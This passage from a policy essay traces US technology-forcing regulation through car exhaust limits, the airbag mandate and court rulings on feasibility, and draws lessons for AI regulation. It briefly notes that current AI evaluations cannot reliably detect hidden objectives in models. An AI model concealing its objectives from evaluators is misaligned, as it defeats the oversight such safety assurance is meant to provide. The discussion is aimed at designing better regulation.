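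The stricter limits of 1981 were more expensive to meet. In *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change*, Chen, Abeles and colleagues (2004) put the cost of emission controls that year at roughly $875 to $1,350 per car, in 2002 dollars. The cost then fell slightly up to 1994 while the limits stayed the same. They also found that regulators usually underestimated the cost and manufacturers usually overestimated it, generally by more. Car prices did not track these costs closely, so it is hard to say how much of the cost buyers paid.

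### Four more years of postponement

Ford and Chrysler asked Congress to freeze the 1974 limits for several years. General Motors undercut their request by testifying that converters were ready. In 1974 Congress kept the interim limits in place for 1975 and 1976, postponed the original limits again, and allowed the EPA to grant one more year of delay.

By early 1975, scientists had begun to worry that converters might turn the sulphur in petrol into harmful amounts of sulphuric acid mist. Russell Train, who now ran the EPA, used that power to postpone the limits while this remained uncertain, but the danger never materialised.

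| Date | Decision | Hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide due | Nitrogen oxides due |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1970 | Clean Air Act | 1975 | 1976 |
| May 1972 | EPA refuses suspension | 1975 | 1976 |
| April 1973 | EPA grants suspension | 1976 | 1976 |
| July 1973 | EPA suspends nitrogen oxide limit | 1976 | 1977 |
| 1974 | Congress amends the Act | 1977 | 1978 |
| Early 1975 | EPA grants a further year | 1978 | 1978 |
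| Summer 1977 | Congress amends the Act | 1980 and 1981 | 1981, at 1.0 gram instead of 0.4 |

By 1977, carmakers had good reason to expect relief. The original limits would have applied to the 1978 models, due that autumn, and Congress acted only a few months before those models were due.

### The three-way catalyst

During these delays, engineers found a way to treat all three pollutants in one converter. Treating nitrogen oxides means removing their oxygen, which can then react with the carbon monoxide and unburned fuel. Rhodium, a rare metal, is good at breaking up nitrogen oxides, so a converter containing rhodium and platinum can do both jobs at once.

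The three-way catalytic converter works well only when the engine burns about 14.5 parts of air to one part of fuel. With more air, the carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons react with the spare oxygen, and the nitrogen oxides pass through. With less air, too little oxygen is left to burn off the carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons. An ordinary carburettor could not keep the mixture that close to this ratio as the driver sped up and slowed down.

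The solution was a feedback loop. A sensor in the exhaust measured the remaining oxygen and sent a signal to a small computer, which supplied more fuel if there was too much oxygen and less if there was too little. The German company Bosch provided the sensor and the fuel injection, Engelhard provided the catalyst, and Volvo put the system in a car.

In early 1975 General Motors' vice president for environmental affairs called the three-way converter "a theoretical possibility". On 2 June 1976 California's air regulators published results for four Volvos, including an allowance for 50,000 miles of wear. The cars averaged 0.20 grams of hydrocarbons, 2.8 of carbon monoxide and 0.17 of nitrogen oxides per mile, below all three original limits. They also used less fuel than the dirtier Volvos sold in other states, because they no longer needed exhaust recirculation or delayed spark timing.

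Critics pointed out that Volvo had used a four-cylinder engine, that the sensor needed replacing every 15,000 miles, and that the catalyst contained about one part rhodium to five parts platinum, while mines yielded the two metals at roughly one to nineteen. The objections had some force for an industry that sold mostly cars with larger engines. In 1977 Congress set a limit of 1.0 gram of nitrogen oxides per mile for 1981, six times what the Volvos had emitted. General Motors planned three-way converters for all its 1981 cars. An early version for California added $165 to $185 to the cost of making a car and $100 to its price.

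Dexter doubts that American companies would have taken the lead. Volvo and Saab had a commercial reason to be first, because they faced rising costs at home and a strong Swedish currency, and they marketed their cars on advanced engineering. The limits created the demand, and a foreign competitor was willing to meet it.

### Success or failure

The table compares what Congress demanded with what the law eventually required of new cars, in grams per mile. The figures for uncontrolled cars come from the EPA's 1973 decision and use its 1975 test, so they differ from the earlier estimates in the Congressional Record.

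| | Cars without controls | Original target | Limit for 1975 models | Limit finally in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 8.7 | 0.41 in 1975 | 1.5 | 0.41 in 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 87 | 3.4 in 1975 | 15 | 3.4 in 1981, with waivers up to 7.0 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 3.5 | 0.4 in 1976 | 3.1 | 1.0 in 1981, then 0.4 in 1994 |

About a third of petrol cars had a carbon monoxide waiver in 1981 and 1982, so full compliance came later still.

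Those who call the rule a failure can cite the delays in every row of the table. The hydrocarbon standard was five years late, carbon monoxide at least six and nitrogen oxides eighteen. The extensions may also have rewarded the firms that did least. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that Chrysler spent only 10 to 16 per cent as much on emissions research as General Motors or Ford, yet it received the same extensions. The short deadlines may also have narrowed the search for solutions. Congress had hoped for new kinds of engine, but with so little time, most companies attached a converter to the old one. Dexter left open whether the converter's success had held back alternatives that might have proved better.

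The case that the regulation succeeded depends on what carmakers would have done without it, and their earlier behaviour offers some evidence. In June 1964 California approved three catalytic devices from outside firms. The carmakers, which had said they could not fit any exhaust controls before the 1967 models, then managed to do so for 1966, using their own engine adjustments and air pumps instead of the catalysts. In 1969 a paper by Chrysler's director of emission control, "We've done the job—What's next?", estimated that developing further controls would cost $10 billion. Lee found that some Ford engineers were interested in Engelhard's converter in the 1960s, but that senior managers cared little for new technology unless customers seemed willing to pay for it.

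The industry changed quickly after the Act. Ford said at the time that a significant design change took it 44 to 60 months. In the less than four years between Nixon's signature and the first 1975 models, the industry put an unproven device into mass production and the oil companies began supplying a new fuel for it. Even the interim limits delivered more than half of the cut in hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide that Congress had wanted between the 1974 and 1975 models. By 1981 the limits for both pollutants were about 95 per cent below an uncontrolled car's emissions.

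The stronger case is that the Act succeeded in advancing the technology, though nobody can say exactly how many years it saved. Carmakers had known about catalysts since the 1950s but did not sell them until the law left them few other options. It is less clear that the Act needed an impossible deadline. The successive interim limits brought about much of the progress. Congress might have achieved as much by announcing a firm 1980 limit at the start, but the industry might also have asked for more time in 1979.

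The argument for regulating AI this way assumes that industries called such demands impossible and then met them. Carmakers met the exhaust limits only after long delays, and for nitrogen oxides they first got a limit two and a half times as high as the original. An AI law that followed this precedent could speed up research and still let developers sell systems for years without the assurance it demanded, in which case its interim requirements would matter as much as its final one.

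## 1969 to 1998: the fight over passive restraints and airbags

While the EPA was forcing carmakers to clean up exhaust, the Department of Transportation was trying to make them protect people in crashes. In November 1970 its road safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), ordered passive restraints for the front seats of all new cars by July 1973. Passive restraints protect occupants in a crash without the occupants having to do anything. Carmakers did not have to put them in every new car until the 1990 models, which went on sale in autumn 1989. That was a delay of sixteen years, compared with five for the hydrocarbon limit.

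### What Standard 208 demanded

The rule amended Standard 208, which since 1967 had required only seat belts. Belts protected their wearers very well. Volvo studied 28,000 crashes in Sweden and found no deaths below 60 mph among people wearing both a lap and a shoulder belt. But in the United States only 20 to 30 per cent of people used lap belts and 1 to 5 per cent used both, according to *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972), the Sixth Circuit appeals court's ruling on the standard. William Haddon, the agency's first head, came from public health and preferred measures that protect people without requiring them to do anything, such as pasteurising milk.

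NHTSA wrote a performance standard. A carmaker had to crash a car into a fixed barrier at 30 mph with dummies in the seats and keep the instrument readings below these limits:

- Chest: a deceleration of 60 g (60 times the acceleration of gravity), apart from very brief peaks.
- Head: a score of 1,000 on a severity index that combines the strength of the deceleration with its duration.
- Upper leg: a load of 1,400 pounds.

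The full version added angled crashes, side impacts and a rollover.

The chest limit restricts how abruptly a person stops. Someone who slows evenly from speed v to a stop over a distance d decelerates at v²/2d. At 30 mph, or 13.4 metres per second, stopping at 60 g takes about 15 centimetres. The Sixth Circuit noted that an airbag could spread the stop over two or three feet, which lowers the deceleration to between 10 and 15 g in this simplified calculation.

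### What engineers had not solved in 1970

The companies argued that only an airbag could keep the readings low enough, and the court found nothing in the record to contradict them.

When a car decelerates suddenly, the airbag's sensor sets off a charge that releases or generates gas. The gas fills a bag folded into the steering wheel or dashboard, the occupant sinks into it, and the bag deflates. All of this has to happen in less than half a second. Ford estimated that the bag had about 40 milliseconds to inflate before the occupant hit the inside of the car, and engineers wanted the sensor to react within the first 20.

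According to Albaum's *Safety Sells* (2005), inventors had patented the airbag in the early 1950s, and serious development began around 1964. Eaton, Yale and Towne, a parts supplier, demonstrated an airbag to the agency in 1968. At the time, Eaton hoped to have a system ready in three or four years, while a Ford spokesman thought ten more likely. Albaum had been an officer of a car insurer that supported airbag rules and does not claim to be neutral, but the book gives the carmakers' objections at length.

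Ford's tests in 1969 showed that a bag inflating close to a standing child's face could strike with fatal force. The bag inflated too late to help in an angled collision. General Motors reported that when a dummy of a six-year-old was leaning on the dashboard, the bag threw it backwards with lethal force. Engineers also worried about the noise, bags going off in normal driving, and whether the sensors would still work after years of disuse. When Ford's chief body engineer tried to demonstrate an airbag outside a public hearing in August 1969, it failed to inflate.

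General Motors was nevertheless optimistic. Its president, Edward Cole, disliked seat belts and strongly backed the airbag. In June 1970 the company offered to make airbags standard on all its 1975 cars, a year or two later than the agency wanted. Haddon, an early supporter, had warned in 1968 against "a forced introduction of an approach before it has been completely evaluated".

### The White House intervenes

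The carmakers asked for more time, and Ford and Chrysler went to court. According to Albaum, who draws on White House tapes, memos and later testimony, Henry Ford II and Lee Iacocca also met President Nixon in the Oval Office on 27 April 1971. Ford complained about pollution controls and Iacocca about the cost of safety rules, especially airbags. Nixon offered little more than sympathy on pollution, but the presidential aide John Ehrlichman later testified that Nixon told him to have the transportation secretary, John Volpe, stop the airbag rule.

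Volpe objected, and after months of negotiation the White House settled for a delay. In October 1971 NHTSA proposed to postpone the requirement until August 1975. Until then, carmakers could instead fit seat belts with an ignition interlock, which prevented the engine from starting until the people in front had buckled up. The agency cited no research on whether interlocks would work, because none existed.

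### *Chrysler* and the missing test

In December 1972, a three-judge panel of the Sixth Circuit unanimously rejected the carmakers' argument that NHTSA could require only devices that were ready to install. The judges found that the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 was meant to make the industry develop new technology. A House committee had refused a request from the manufacturers' association to tie safety standards to the industry's pace of innovation. NHTSA could therefore set requirements that forced companies to spend more on safety research than they otherwise would, but it could not demand the impossible or put a manufacturer out of business.

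The carmakers won their challenge to the test. The Act required standards "stated in objective terms", which the majority took to mean that a test repeated under the same conditions must give the same result, and that a car must pass or fail on instrument readings rather than opinion. NHTSA had adopted a dummy specification from the Society of Automotive Engineers that left important features open. Dummies could differ in neck stiffness, which changed the forces on the head, and in their chests and heads. A committee of the society had said that the specification was suitable only as a guide.

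NHTSA replied that this was the best dummy available and that a better specification would follow. It also promised not to penalise a company whose car passed the company's own test but failed NHTSA's because of differences between the dummies. The court called that promise "illusory", since officials would have to judge whether the dummies had caused the failure. The majority held that NHTSA could require companies to invent a safety device, but not to invent the instrument for measuring it at the same time. The court struck out the dummy specification and told NHTSA to delay the passive restraint requirement until a reasonable time after it had issued a proper specification.

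Judge William Miller dissented on this point. He thought "objective" meant only "measurable", and that the limits for the chest, head and leg were already measurable. He argued that test methods advance when a new technology needs them, so it made no sense to demand a finished test before NHTSA could require the device. The industry could develop both together, as long as NHTSA published the full test a reasonable time before the deadline. He feared that the majority's approach would postpone the airbag indefinitely.

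Russell's proposal would require an AI developer to invent both the safeguard and the means of checking it. Miller would have allowed a comparable demand, but the majority refused it. The majority was interpreting one statute, and a legislature could leave that statute's word "objective" out of an AI law. Even then, the majority's practical worry would remain, because a company cannot know whether it has complied if two properly conducted tests can give different results.

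NHTSA fixed the dummy problem quickly. It proposed a new dummy in April 1973 and adopted it in August, eight months after the ruling. Rhule recounts in a paper for the agency that NHTSA created a separate part of the federal regulations for dummy specifications. General Motors had developed the new dummy with Alderson Research Laboratories, which supports Miller's view that the industry could help build the test. But the engineers already had a dummy and knew which parts of it needed tighter specifications. Nobody has a comparable list of fixes that would turn today's AI evaluations into a reliable test for hidden objectives.

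Even this short delay disrupted General Motors' airbag plans. The company had planned to build 100,000 cars with airbags for 1974 and a million for 1975. Cole cut those numbers to 50,000 and 100,000, citing the late dummy rule for the first reduction.

### The interlock and its repeal

Most carmakers chose the interlock for their 1974 models, and it got more people to wear belts. In a survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 44 per cent of drivers in interlock cars wore both belts, compared with 8 per cent in cars that had only a buzzer and a warning light.

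Drivers hated the interlock, and many owners had it disconnected. Newspapers reported that faulty interlocks had stranded people. In August 1974 the House of Representatives voted 339 to 49 for an amendment that would have banned the device and stopped NHTSA from requiring passive restraints without offering belts as an alternative. The final law, which President Ford signed that October, banned the interlock and the continuous buzzer but still allowed NHTSA to require passive restraints. NHTSA now had to submit any such rule to Congress, where the two houses could veto it.

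### General Motors' airbag cars

General Motors put airbags in 1,000 Chevrolets for a trial in 1973, then offered them as an option on Cadillacs and some Buicks and Oldsmobiles from 1974 to 1976. It sold about 10,000. The company said in 1975 that it had spent $60 million on the system and lost $250 on each one it sold.

Lee and colleagues call the sales remarkably low, given that buyers who chose airbags avoided the interlock. But these were large cars, and the fuel crisis that began in late 1973 had sharply reduced demand for them. The trial also produced little evidence about safety, because by May 1975 the airbags had inflated in only 44 crashes, mostly at low speed.

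There was so little road experience with airbags that the argument depended on estimates. Four General Motors engineers reviewed 706 fatal crashes and judged that airbags alone would have saved 18 per cent of the victims, and lap and shoulder belts 31 per cent if everyone had worn them. An actuary at Allstate, an insurer that favoured airbags, objected that the sample contained too many severe crashes. NHTSA estimated in December 1974 that airbags with lap belts would save 11,600 lives a year, and ordinary belts 2,700.

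Much of the disagreement was about whether people would wear seat belts. NHTSA expected belt use to fall to 20 per cent after the interlock ban. If a fifth of the victims in the General Motors study had worn belts, the belts would have saved about 6 per cent of all the victims (0.20 × 31), a third of the company's figure for airbags. The carmakers proposed making belt use compulsory. The Australian state of Victoria had done so in 1970, and belt use in its cities reached 75 per cent, but no American state had followed.

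### Three secretaries and the Supreme Court

The Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) recounts the next three decisions, each by a different transportation secretary. In December 1976 William Coleman found passive restraints technologically and economically feasible but suspended the requirement because he expected the public to resist them as it had resisted the interlock. He proposed a trial with up to 500,000 cars instead. His successor under President Carter, Brock Adams, considered the trial unnecessary and in 1977 issued a new rule that would begin with large cars in the 1982 model year. The D.C. Circuit upheld the rule in *Pacific Legal Foundation* against challenges from opposite sides. Under President Reagan, Andrew Lewis reopened the question in February 1981, citing the car industry's economic difficulties, and NHTSA rescinded the rule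 that autumn.

| Date | Decision | Passive restraints due |
|---|---|---|
| July 1969 | Agency announces its plan | January 1972 |
| May 1970 | Formal proposal | January 1973 |
| November 1970 | First final rule | July 1973, front seats |
| March 1971 | Revised rule | August 1973, front seats |
| February 1972 | Interlock option becomes final | August 1975 |
| 1975 | One-year extension | August 1976 |
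| December 1976 | Coleman suspends the requirement | No date |
| 1977 | Adams issues a new rule | 1982 to 1984 models |
| April 1981 | Lewis delays the first stage | From September 1982 |
| Autumn 1981 | NHTSA rescinds the rule | No date |
| July 1984 | New rule under Elizabeth Dole | 1987 to 1990 models |

NHTSA's reason for rescinding the rule in 1981 shows a weakness of performance standards. In 1977 it had assumed that 60 per cent of new cars would have airbags and the rest automatic belts, which are attached to the door and close around the occupant. By 1981 carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99 per cent of new cars, and most of the belts would be easy to detach. Such a belt could protect a dummy in a crash test but not a driver who had unhooked it. NHTSA concluded that it could no longer count on any significant benefit from a rule that would cost about $1 billion.

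State Farm, a car insurer, sued with an insurers' association. All nine justices agreed that NHTSA had acted arbitrarily because it had not discussed the obvious response if detachable belts were useless, which was to stop accepting them and require airbags. Five of the nine also thought that it had dismissed the belts too quickly. An occasional belt user has to fasten an ordinary belt on every trip, whereas an automatic belt keeps working until someone detaches it. The Court ordered NHTSA to reconsider and give reasons, but did not order it to restore the rule.

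### The 1984 rule and the spread of airbags

Elizabeth Dole, the next secretary, issued the rule that lasted. According to a later Department of Justice brief, it required passive restraints in a growing share of each company's cars over a four-year phase-in that began on 1 September 1986. Under an escape clause that Albaum calls the "trapdoor", the requirement would lapse if states with two-thirds of the country's population passed seat belt laws that met federal conditions by April 1989. This gave carmakers a reason to campaign for belt laws. Many states passed them, but too few of the laws met the conditions, and the requirement stayed.

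Carmakers could still choose automatic belts, and many did at first. Chrysler made driver airbags standard in all its American-built cars in 1988, and Ford began fitting airbags to its models in 1989. In 1991 Congress replaced this choice with a design standard that required airbags for the driver and front passenger in all cars from the 1998 model year.

NHTSA estimates that frontal airbags saved about 50,000 lives in the United States between 1987 and 2017. That is far below the 9,000 lives a year that the agency forecast in 1980 for passive restraints, partly because most Americans had since started wearing seat belts.

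### Deaths caused by airbags

As passenger airbags spread in the 1990s, they began killing children and small adults. Airbags that inflated in low-speed crashes caused more than 290 deaths between 1990 and 2008, mostly in cars from before the 1998 model year. Many of the victims were children not wearing seat belts, or babies in rear-facing seats close to the dashboard.

Engineers had known of the danger to children since 1969 but thought they were overcoming it. In 1972 General Motors reported good results from testing a bag that unrolled more gently on dummies of three-year-olds, and a White House committee wrote that the risk to children appeared "to be resolved or in the process of resolution".

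The official crash test did not check this because its dummy represented an average-sized man, about 5 feet 9 inches tall. A bag had to be large and inflate very fast to stop a man of that size without a belt at 30 mph, and that force endangered a child close to it. A carmaker could therefore pass the test with a bag that might kill a smaller passenger. In 1972 the carmakers had also complained that the earlier dummy poorly predicted how a human body would respond. The Sixth Circuit did not decide that complaint because it had already rejected the dummy as inconsistent. The 1973 dummy gave repeatable results but still represented only one size of person.

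In 1996 NHTSA drew up a plan to reduce the risks from airbags, and it soon allowed a milder test that let carmakers install less forceful ones. In 1998 Congress ordered the agency to protect people of different sizes while minimising the danger to infants and children. The rule that followed required tests with what NHTSA called "an entire family of test dummies". NHTSA's *Anthropomorphic Test Dummy; Occupant Crash Protection* (2000) added a more lifelike six-year-old dummy. Regulators of AI would face a similar problem if they made developers pass a fixed set of evaluations, because the evaluations could be perfectly repeatable and still omit the situation in which a model does harm.

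### Why the exhaust limits worked sooner

Both programmes began around 1970 and applied to the same companies, but the EPA's produced results much earlier than NHTSA's. Gerard and Lave attribute the difference to how the government carried out the rules. NHTSA could postpone its own deadline, while the EPA needed Congress to approve any long delay, so carmakers had more reason to take the EPA seriously.

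The chronology supports this well, since NHTSA moved the date five times between 1969 and 1975 without a vote in Congress. The Oval Office meeting is even better evidence, because the same executives complained about both programmes on the same day. Nixon could order his transportation secretary to stop a regulation, but he could not stop the exhaust deadlines that way because they were in a statute. Still, Congress probably would not have defended an airbag deadline. It postponed the exhaust limits itself, and in 1974 the House voted heavily against compulsory passive restraints.

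What companies had to do during the delays probably mattered as much. The EPA's interim exhaust limits gave carmakers experience with the converters they would need for the final ones, but carmakers learned nothing about airbags from NHTSA's interim option, an interlocked seat belt. An AI law that accepted a substitute for safety assurance while the science matured could likewise leave companies with no experience of the assurance it eventually required, unless the substitute was a step towards it.

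Lee and colleagues object that Gerard and Lave treat the technology as a black box. Airbags appeared in a few cars in 1973, but that did not mean the industry had a finished system, particularly since suppliers and carmakers had to develop it together. General Motors had no satisfactory passive system for the back seat that year, and in 1974 Ford had not started work on a system for small cars. An airbag's sensor also had to suit the structure of each model, whereas a catalytic converter could be fitted into the exhaust pipe of an existing design. The later deaths of children from airbags are further evidence that the device was less ready than its supporters believed.

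But unfinished technology cannot explain the whole delay. The catalytic converter was also unproven in 1972, yet carmakers were mass-producing it within three years. Coleman suspended the airbag rule even though he had found the technology feasible. Lee and colleagues themselves found that airbag patents rose with regulatory pressure, which suggests that a firmer deadline might have led to more of the missing work being done sooner.

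A third explanation is consumer demand. John Graham's *Auto Safety* (1989), as Lee and colleagues summarise it, argues that carmakers adopted airbags in the late 1980s mainly because customers had become willing to pay for safety. Albaum partly agrees, writing that airbags beat automatic belts because customers thought they were safer, and that they later spread through Europe and Australia because of demand. But Chrysler and Ford moved to airbags during the phase-in, when they had to install some kind of passive restraint anyway. Most likely, the rule forced companies to install a passive restraint, and demand led them to choose airbags.

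NHTSA became less ambitious. The legal scholars Mashaw and Harfst find that by the mid-1980s it had largely stopped writing new standards and turned to recalling defective cars, mainly because of its defeats in court. When Congress pushed it back into rulemaking starting in 1991, the agency mostly required carmakers to put existing technology in more vehicles.

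## 1973 to 2026: what courts require of a rule that exceeds existing technology

Courts ruled against NHTSA over its crash-test dummy and its explanations, but none denied that it could require a device nobody had finished. American judges have mostly let other regulators require future technology too, where the statute allows it and the agency can explain why the technology should be ready in time. The cases differ mainly in how good that explanation has to be.

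These requirements apply to agencies. When Congress writes a limit into a statute, as it did for car exhaust in 1970, no one has to convince a court that firms can meet it. Courts considered the exhaust limits only when four manufacturers challenged the EPA's refusal to suspend them.

### "Available" by the deadline

To get the suspension, a manufacturer had to show that effective technology was "not available". In *International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus*, the companies argued that only technology that existed when they applied, in spring 1972, counted as available. The D.C. Circuit rejected that reading because the companies' own engineers had admitted they could keep improving the technology while factories prepared for the new models. The EPA could therefore consider what technology would probably be available by the deadline.

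Judge Harold Leventhal's majority opinion limited such forecasts. The EPA had to leave enough time for production and could not consult a "crystal ball". It could predict from the known parts of existing converter systems, but it needed a reason for every improvement it assumed.

The companies had to present evidence first, because they held the test data. They had to show that the technology was more likely than not to be unavailable, and they did so with results from actual cars. The EPA replied that this evidence was not enough to settle the question. The court thought the agency was close to demanding proof beyond a reasonable doubt, even though the companies had handed over all the available data.

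The EPA then had to justify the calculations it had used to override those tests, and it failed. It had not explained its deterioration factors or estimated its own margin of error, although the National Academy of Sciences put the error in the manufacturers' data alone at 20 to 30 per cent. On the EPA's view, Leventhal wrote, one working light bulb would be enough to prove the principle of electric light, but nobody had yet seen one work.

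Chief Judge David Bazelon agreed that the EPA should reconsider, but he did not think judges were competent to check its statistics. He wanted the agency to let companies challenge its methods before it made a decision. The EPA had published its technical appendix more than two months after refusing the suspension, so the companies could challenge the calculations only in court.

The majority accepted that the EPA could refuse a suspension even if carmakers then offered fewer models and engine types, as long as they could meet the general demand for new cars. But the agency had to make a finding on whether they could meet that demand, and it had not made one.

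### The penalty on the firm that prepared best

The amount of proof the court required from the EPA depended on which mistake would do more harm. George Allen, a member of the agency's hearing panel, had argued that wrongly refusing to suspend the limits was the safer error. The EPA could still relax the limits if nobody could meet them in 1975, but it probably could not withdraw a suspension if the technology turned out to be ready, because companies would already have relied on the delay.

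The court reached the opposite conclusion. A year's delay would add little pollution, because the 1974 standards already required cuts of 80 per cent in hydrocarbons and 69 per cent in carbon monoxide compared with uncontrolled cars. Refusing the delay might even make the air worse if drivers disliked the 1975 models and kept their older, dirtier cars. Because about one American job in seven depended on car production, the judges did not believe the EPA would ever shut the industry down. They expected the agency to hold firm until factories had started preparing for the new models, and then give way.

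Relaxing the limits in 1974 would punish Ford, which was ahead of General Motors in testing the EPA's preferred catalyst. Suppose Ford equipped its factories for the strict limits, but General Motors could not meet them and the EPA relaxed them for everyone. Ford would be left with cars that cost more and, with the technology of the time, accelerated worse and used more fuel. General Motors could sell cheaper cars that drove better. Leventhal wrote that the case was "haunted by the irony" that Ford's lead might work against it.

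The same problem could arise with AI. A developer that spent a year gathering safety evidence would fall behind its rivals if the government waived the requirement at the last minute because they had none. Companies that expected a waiver would have good reason to delay gathering evidence.

The court's fear for Ford was never tested, because the EPA granted the suspension well before production of the 1975 models. But the court was too optimistic about its remedy. It called the one-year suspension a "safety valve" that would make the next deadline firmer and warned that its ruling gave no support for further delays, yet several more followed.

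### The 1981 test for a prediction

The next important case concerned soot from diesel cars. In 1980 the EPA limited soot emissions to 0.60 grams per mile for 1982 models and 0.20 grams for 1985 models. Diesels tested for the 1979 model year had emitted between 0.23 grams (a Volkswagen Rabbit) and 0.84 grams (an Oldsmobile). The agency was counting on carmakers to meet the lower limit with the trap-oxidizer, a filter that catches soot and periodically burns it off. The most durable one reported to the EPA had caught about 55 per cent of the soot and lasted 12,800 miles on an Opel, but it needed to last at least 50,000 miles.

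General Motors argued that nobody could say when a working trap would exist, so the EPA could not set a limit that depended on one, whatever the date. Judge Abner Mikva (1981), in *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. U. S. Environmental Protection Agency*, answered for the D.C. Circuit that if courts expected the certainty appropriate to existing technology, the agency could never act until the technology existed. The EPA's prediction would be reasonable if the agency did three things:

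1. It answered any theoretical objections to the technology.
2. It identified the major steps still needed to perfect it.
3. It gave plausible reasons for believing that the industry could complete each step in the time available.

The agency did not have to solve every engineering problem itself or rebut speculation that something unspecified might go wrong.

The trap-oxidizer met the court's test. Nobody disputed the principle, and experiments had shown that burning off the soot could keep a filter working for over 10,000 miles. The EPA named three remaining tasks: finding a durable filter material, choosing a way to burn the soot, and building a control to start the burning automatically. General Motors gave a similar list. The filter material was the hardest task, and the court accepted the EPA's reasons for optimism about it. Many materials worked well at first, researchers had made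 rapid progress in the previous 18 months, and manufacturers had said that 1985 might be possible. Few long tests had been done because the work was new, not because traps had repeatedly failed them.

Mikva explained why the EPA needed less proof than in 1973. The agency had given companies two to two and a half years to finish the design and about the same time to prepare for production. If research stalled, it could relax the limit before any company had committed its factories, so it would not penalise a company that was ahead of its rivals, as the 1973 court had feared. In 1972 the agency had also been reinterpreting test results that went against its conclusion, whereas in 1980 it was forecasting research that engineers had yet to do.

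An agency may therefore have to prove that its tests were valid, representative and statistically significant if it claims that firms can meet a limit with existing equipment, but it needs only plausible reasons to claim that better equipment will arrive in five years. The leniency makes sense because nobody can run a statistical test on a future invention, but it also lets through forecasts that turn out to be wrong. The EPA, for example, later postponed the 0.20-gram limit to the 1987 models.

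The opinion also quotes a 1970 Senate report that explains why Congress had not set a particulate limit in the Clean Air Act itself. No technique yet existed for measuring these emissions from cars. The committee did not expect one until 1972, and it told the agency to set standards once the methods were ready. The same Congress did demand a 90 per cent cut in gases that engineers could measure. Its treatment of particulates is probably the closest precedent in the car cases to the problem of AI safety assurance, and it favours developing the measurement before setting the limit.

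### Vinyl chloride, lead and cotton dust

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department, must protect workers from toxic substances "to the extent feasible". One such substance is vinyl chloride, the gas used to make PVC plastic. In January 1974 the chemical company B. F. Goodrich reported that three workers from its Louisville plant had died of an extremely rare liver cancer. OSHA cut the exposure limit from 500 parts per million to 50 that April, and in October it adopted a limit of 1, averaged over eight hours, to take effect in January 1975.

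In March, the manufacturers' trade association had said that any limit below 50 parts per million (ppm) would be "all but impossible to meet" and would mean liquidating a major industry. The Cry Wolf Project reproduces the statement. OSHA's own consultant doubted that PVC plants could get below 10 to 15 ppm by engineering alone. OSHA conceded that no manufacturer was known to have reached 1 ppm, that all forecasts were largely conjecture, and that plants would not reach that level for every job in the near future. It expected that they would eventually reach it for most jobs, most of the time.

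The Second Circuit appeals court in New York upheld the limit. Tom Clark (1975), a retired Supreme Court justice, wrote in *Society of the Plastics Industry v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration* that the Secretary of Labor "is not restricted by the status quo" and could require new technology. He added that the companies "simply need more faith in their own technological potentialities". He had some evidence for this, since Goodrich had reduced average levels in several plants from 35–40 parts per million to 12–13 within months. Where engineering fell short, workers could wear respirators, so employers could comply even if OSHA's forecast was wrong.

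The manufacturers also argued that OSHA had not shown that exposure at such low levels was dangerous. No expert could name a safe level, and the industry's own study had found fatal cancers in mice at 50 parts per million. OSHA had responded by choosing roughly the lowest level that instruments could reliably detect, and the court accepted this. Inspectors could measure the gas, even though scientists were unsure how dangerous it was and how far plants could reduce it.

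OSHA was soon proved right. The Office of Technology Assessment, which did research for Congress, found in *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995) that the main industries complied fully within 18 months. They mostly used measures that OSHA had expected, such as sealing leaks, improving ventilation and automating processes. But within a year of the rule, a company also began selling a process that OSHA had not foreseen, which stripped leftover gas from the plastic and improved both production and safety.

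Two later cases settled what "feasible" meant. In *United Steelworkers v. Marshall* (1980), on airborne lead, the D.C. Circuit required OSHA to show a reasonable possibility that a typical firm could meet the limit in most of its operations. The agency also had to show that the cost was unlikely to threaten the industry's existence or competitive structure, even if some weaker firms failed. In *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981), on cotton dust, the Supreme Court read "feasible" to mean "capable of being done," so OSHA did not have to prove that the benefits of a health standard exceeded its costs.

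The courts upheld all three standards for the industries in this table, but the results were very different. The figures come from the Office of Technology Assessment.

| Standard and industry | Change in limit | Forecast cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinyl chloride, 1974: manufacturers of the gas and of PVC | 500 to 1 part per million | About $1 billion | Compliance in 18 months for $228–278 million |
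| Cotton dust, 1978: textile mills, yarn-making limit | 1,000 to 200 micrograms per cubic metre | $280 million a year | Compliance for about $83 million a year |
| Lead, 1978: smelters that recycle scrap | 200 to 50 micrograms per cubic metre | About $150 million in equipment | $20 million at most spent on equipment by early 1994, with most plants still above the old limit |

The textile mills' costs were low partly because foreign competition was already pushing them to buy faster machines, which also produced less dust. Lead smelters had no such advantage. OSHA had good evidence that most of them could reach 100 micrograms with conventional equipment, but for 50 it relied partly on a new smelting process and, in the longer run, on refining lead in solution instead of in a furnace. The only American smelter to use the new process went bankrupt in the mid-1980s, and refining in solution was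 still "on the horizon" a decade later.

The price of lead also fell sharply after 1979, and OSHA enforced the engineering requirement weakly. The smelters relied on respirators, protective clothing and washing facilities instead. Workers' blood lead levels fell appreciably, so the rule did some good, but it did not bring about the engineering controls it was meant to force. The vinyl chloride plants used respirators until engineering controls could meet the standard, but the smelters kept using them in place of such controls.

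A court's approval therefore shows only that the agency's forecast was reasonable when the agency made it, and is poor evidence that the technology will arrive. In a panel discussion printed with Klevorick (1990), in *Technology Forcing*, the law professor Howard Latin said that most programmes intended to force technology had failed, largely because agencies could not set credible targets. He argued that officials prefer to ask what technology exists now because they can find an answer and defend it. Latin gave no count of failures, but the preference he described fits NHTSA's retreat to existing technology after its defeats in court.

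### "Adequately demonstrated" technology and the 2024 carbon rule

Some statutes give agencies less freedom to base standards on future technology. For toxic pollutants from vehicles, the Clean Air Act requires the EPA to consider "technology which will be available", a phrase the D.C. Circuit (2003) quoted when it reviewed those standards. For power plants and factories, section 111 of the same Act bases the limit on the best system for reducing emissions that the EPA, taking cost into account, finds "adequately demonstrated".

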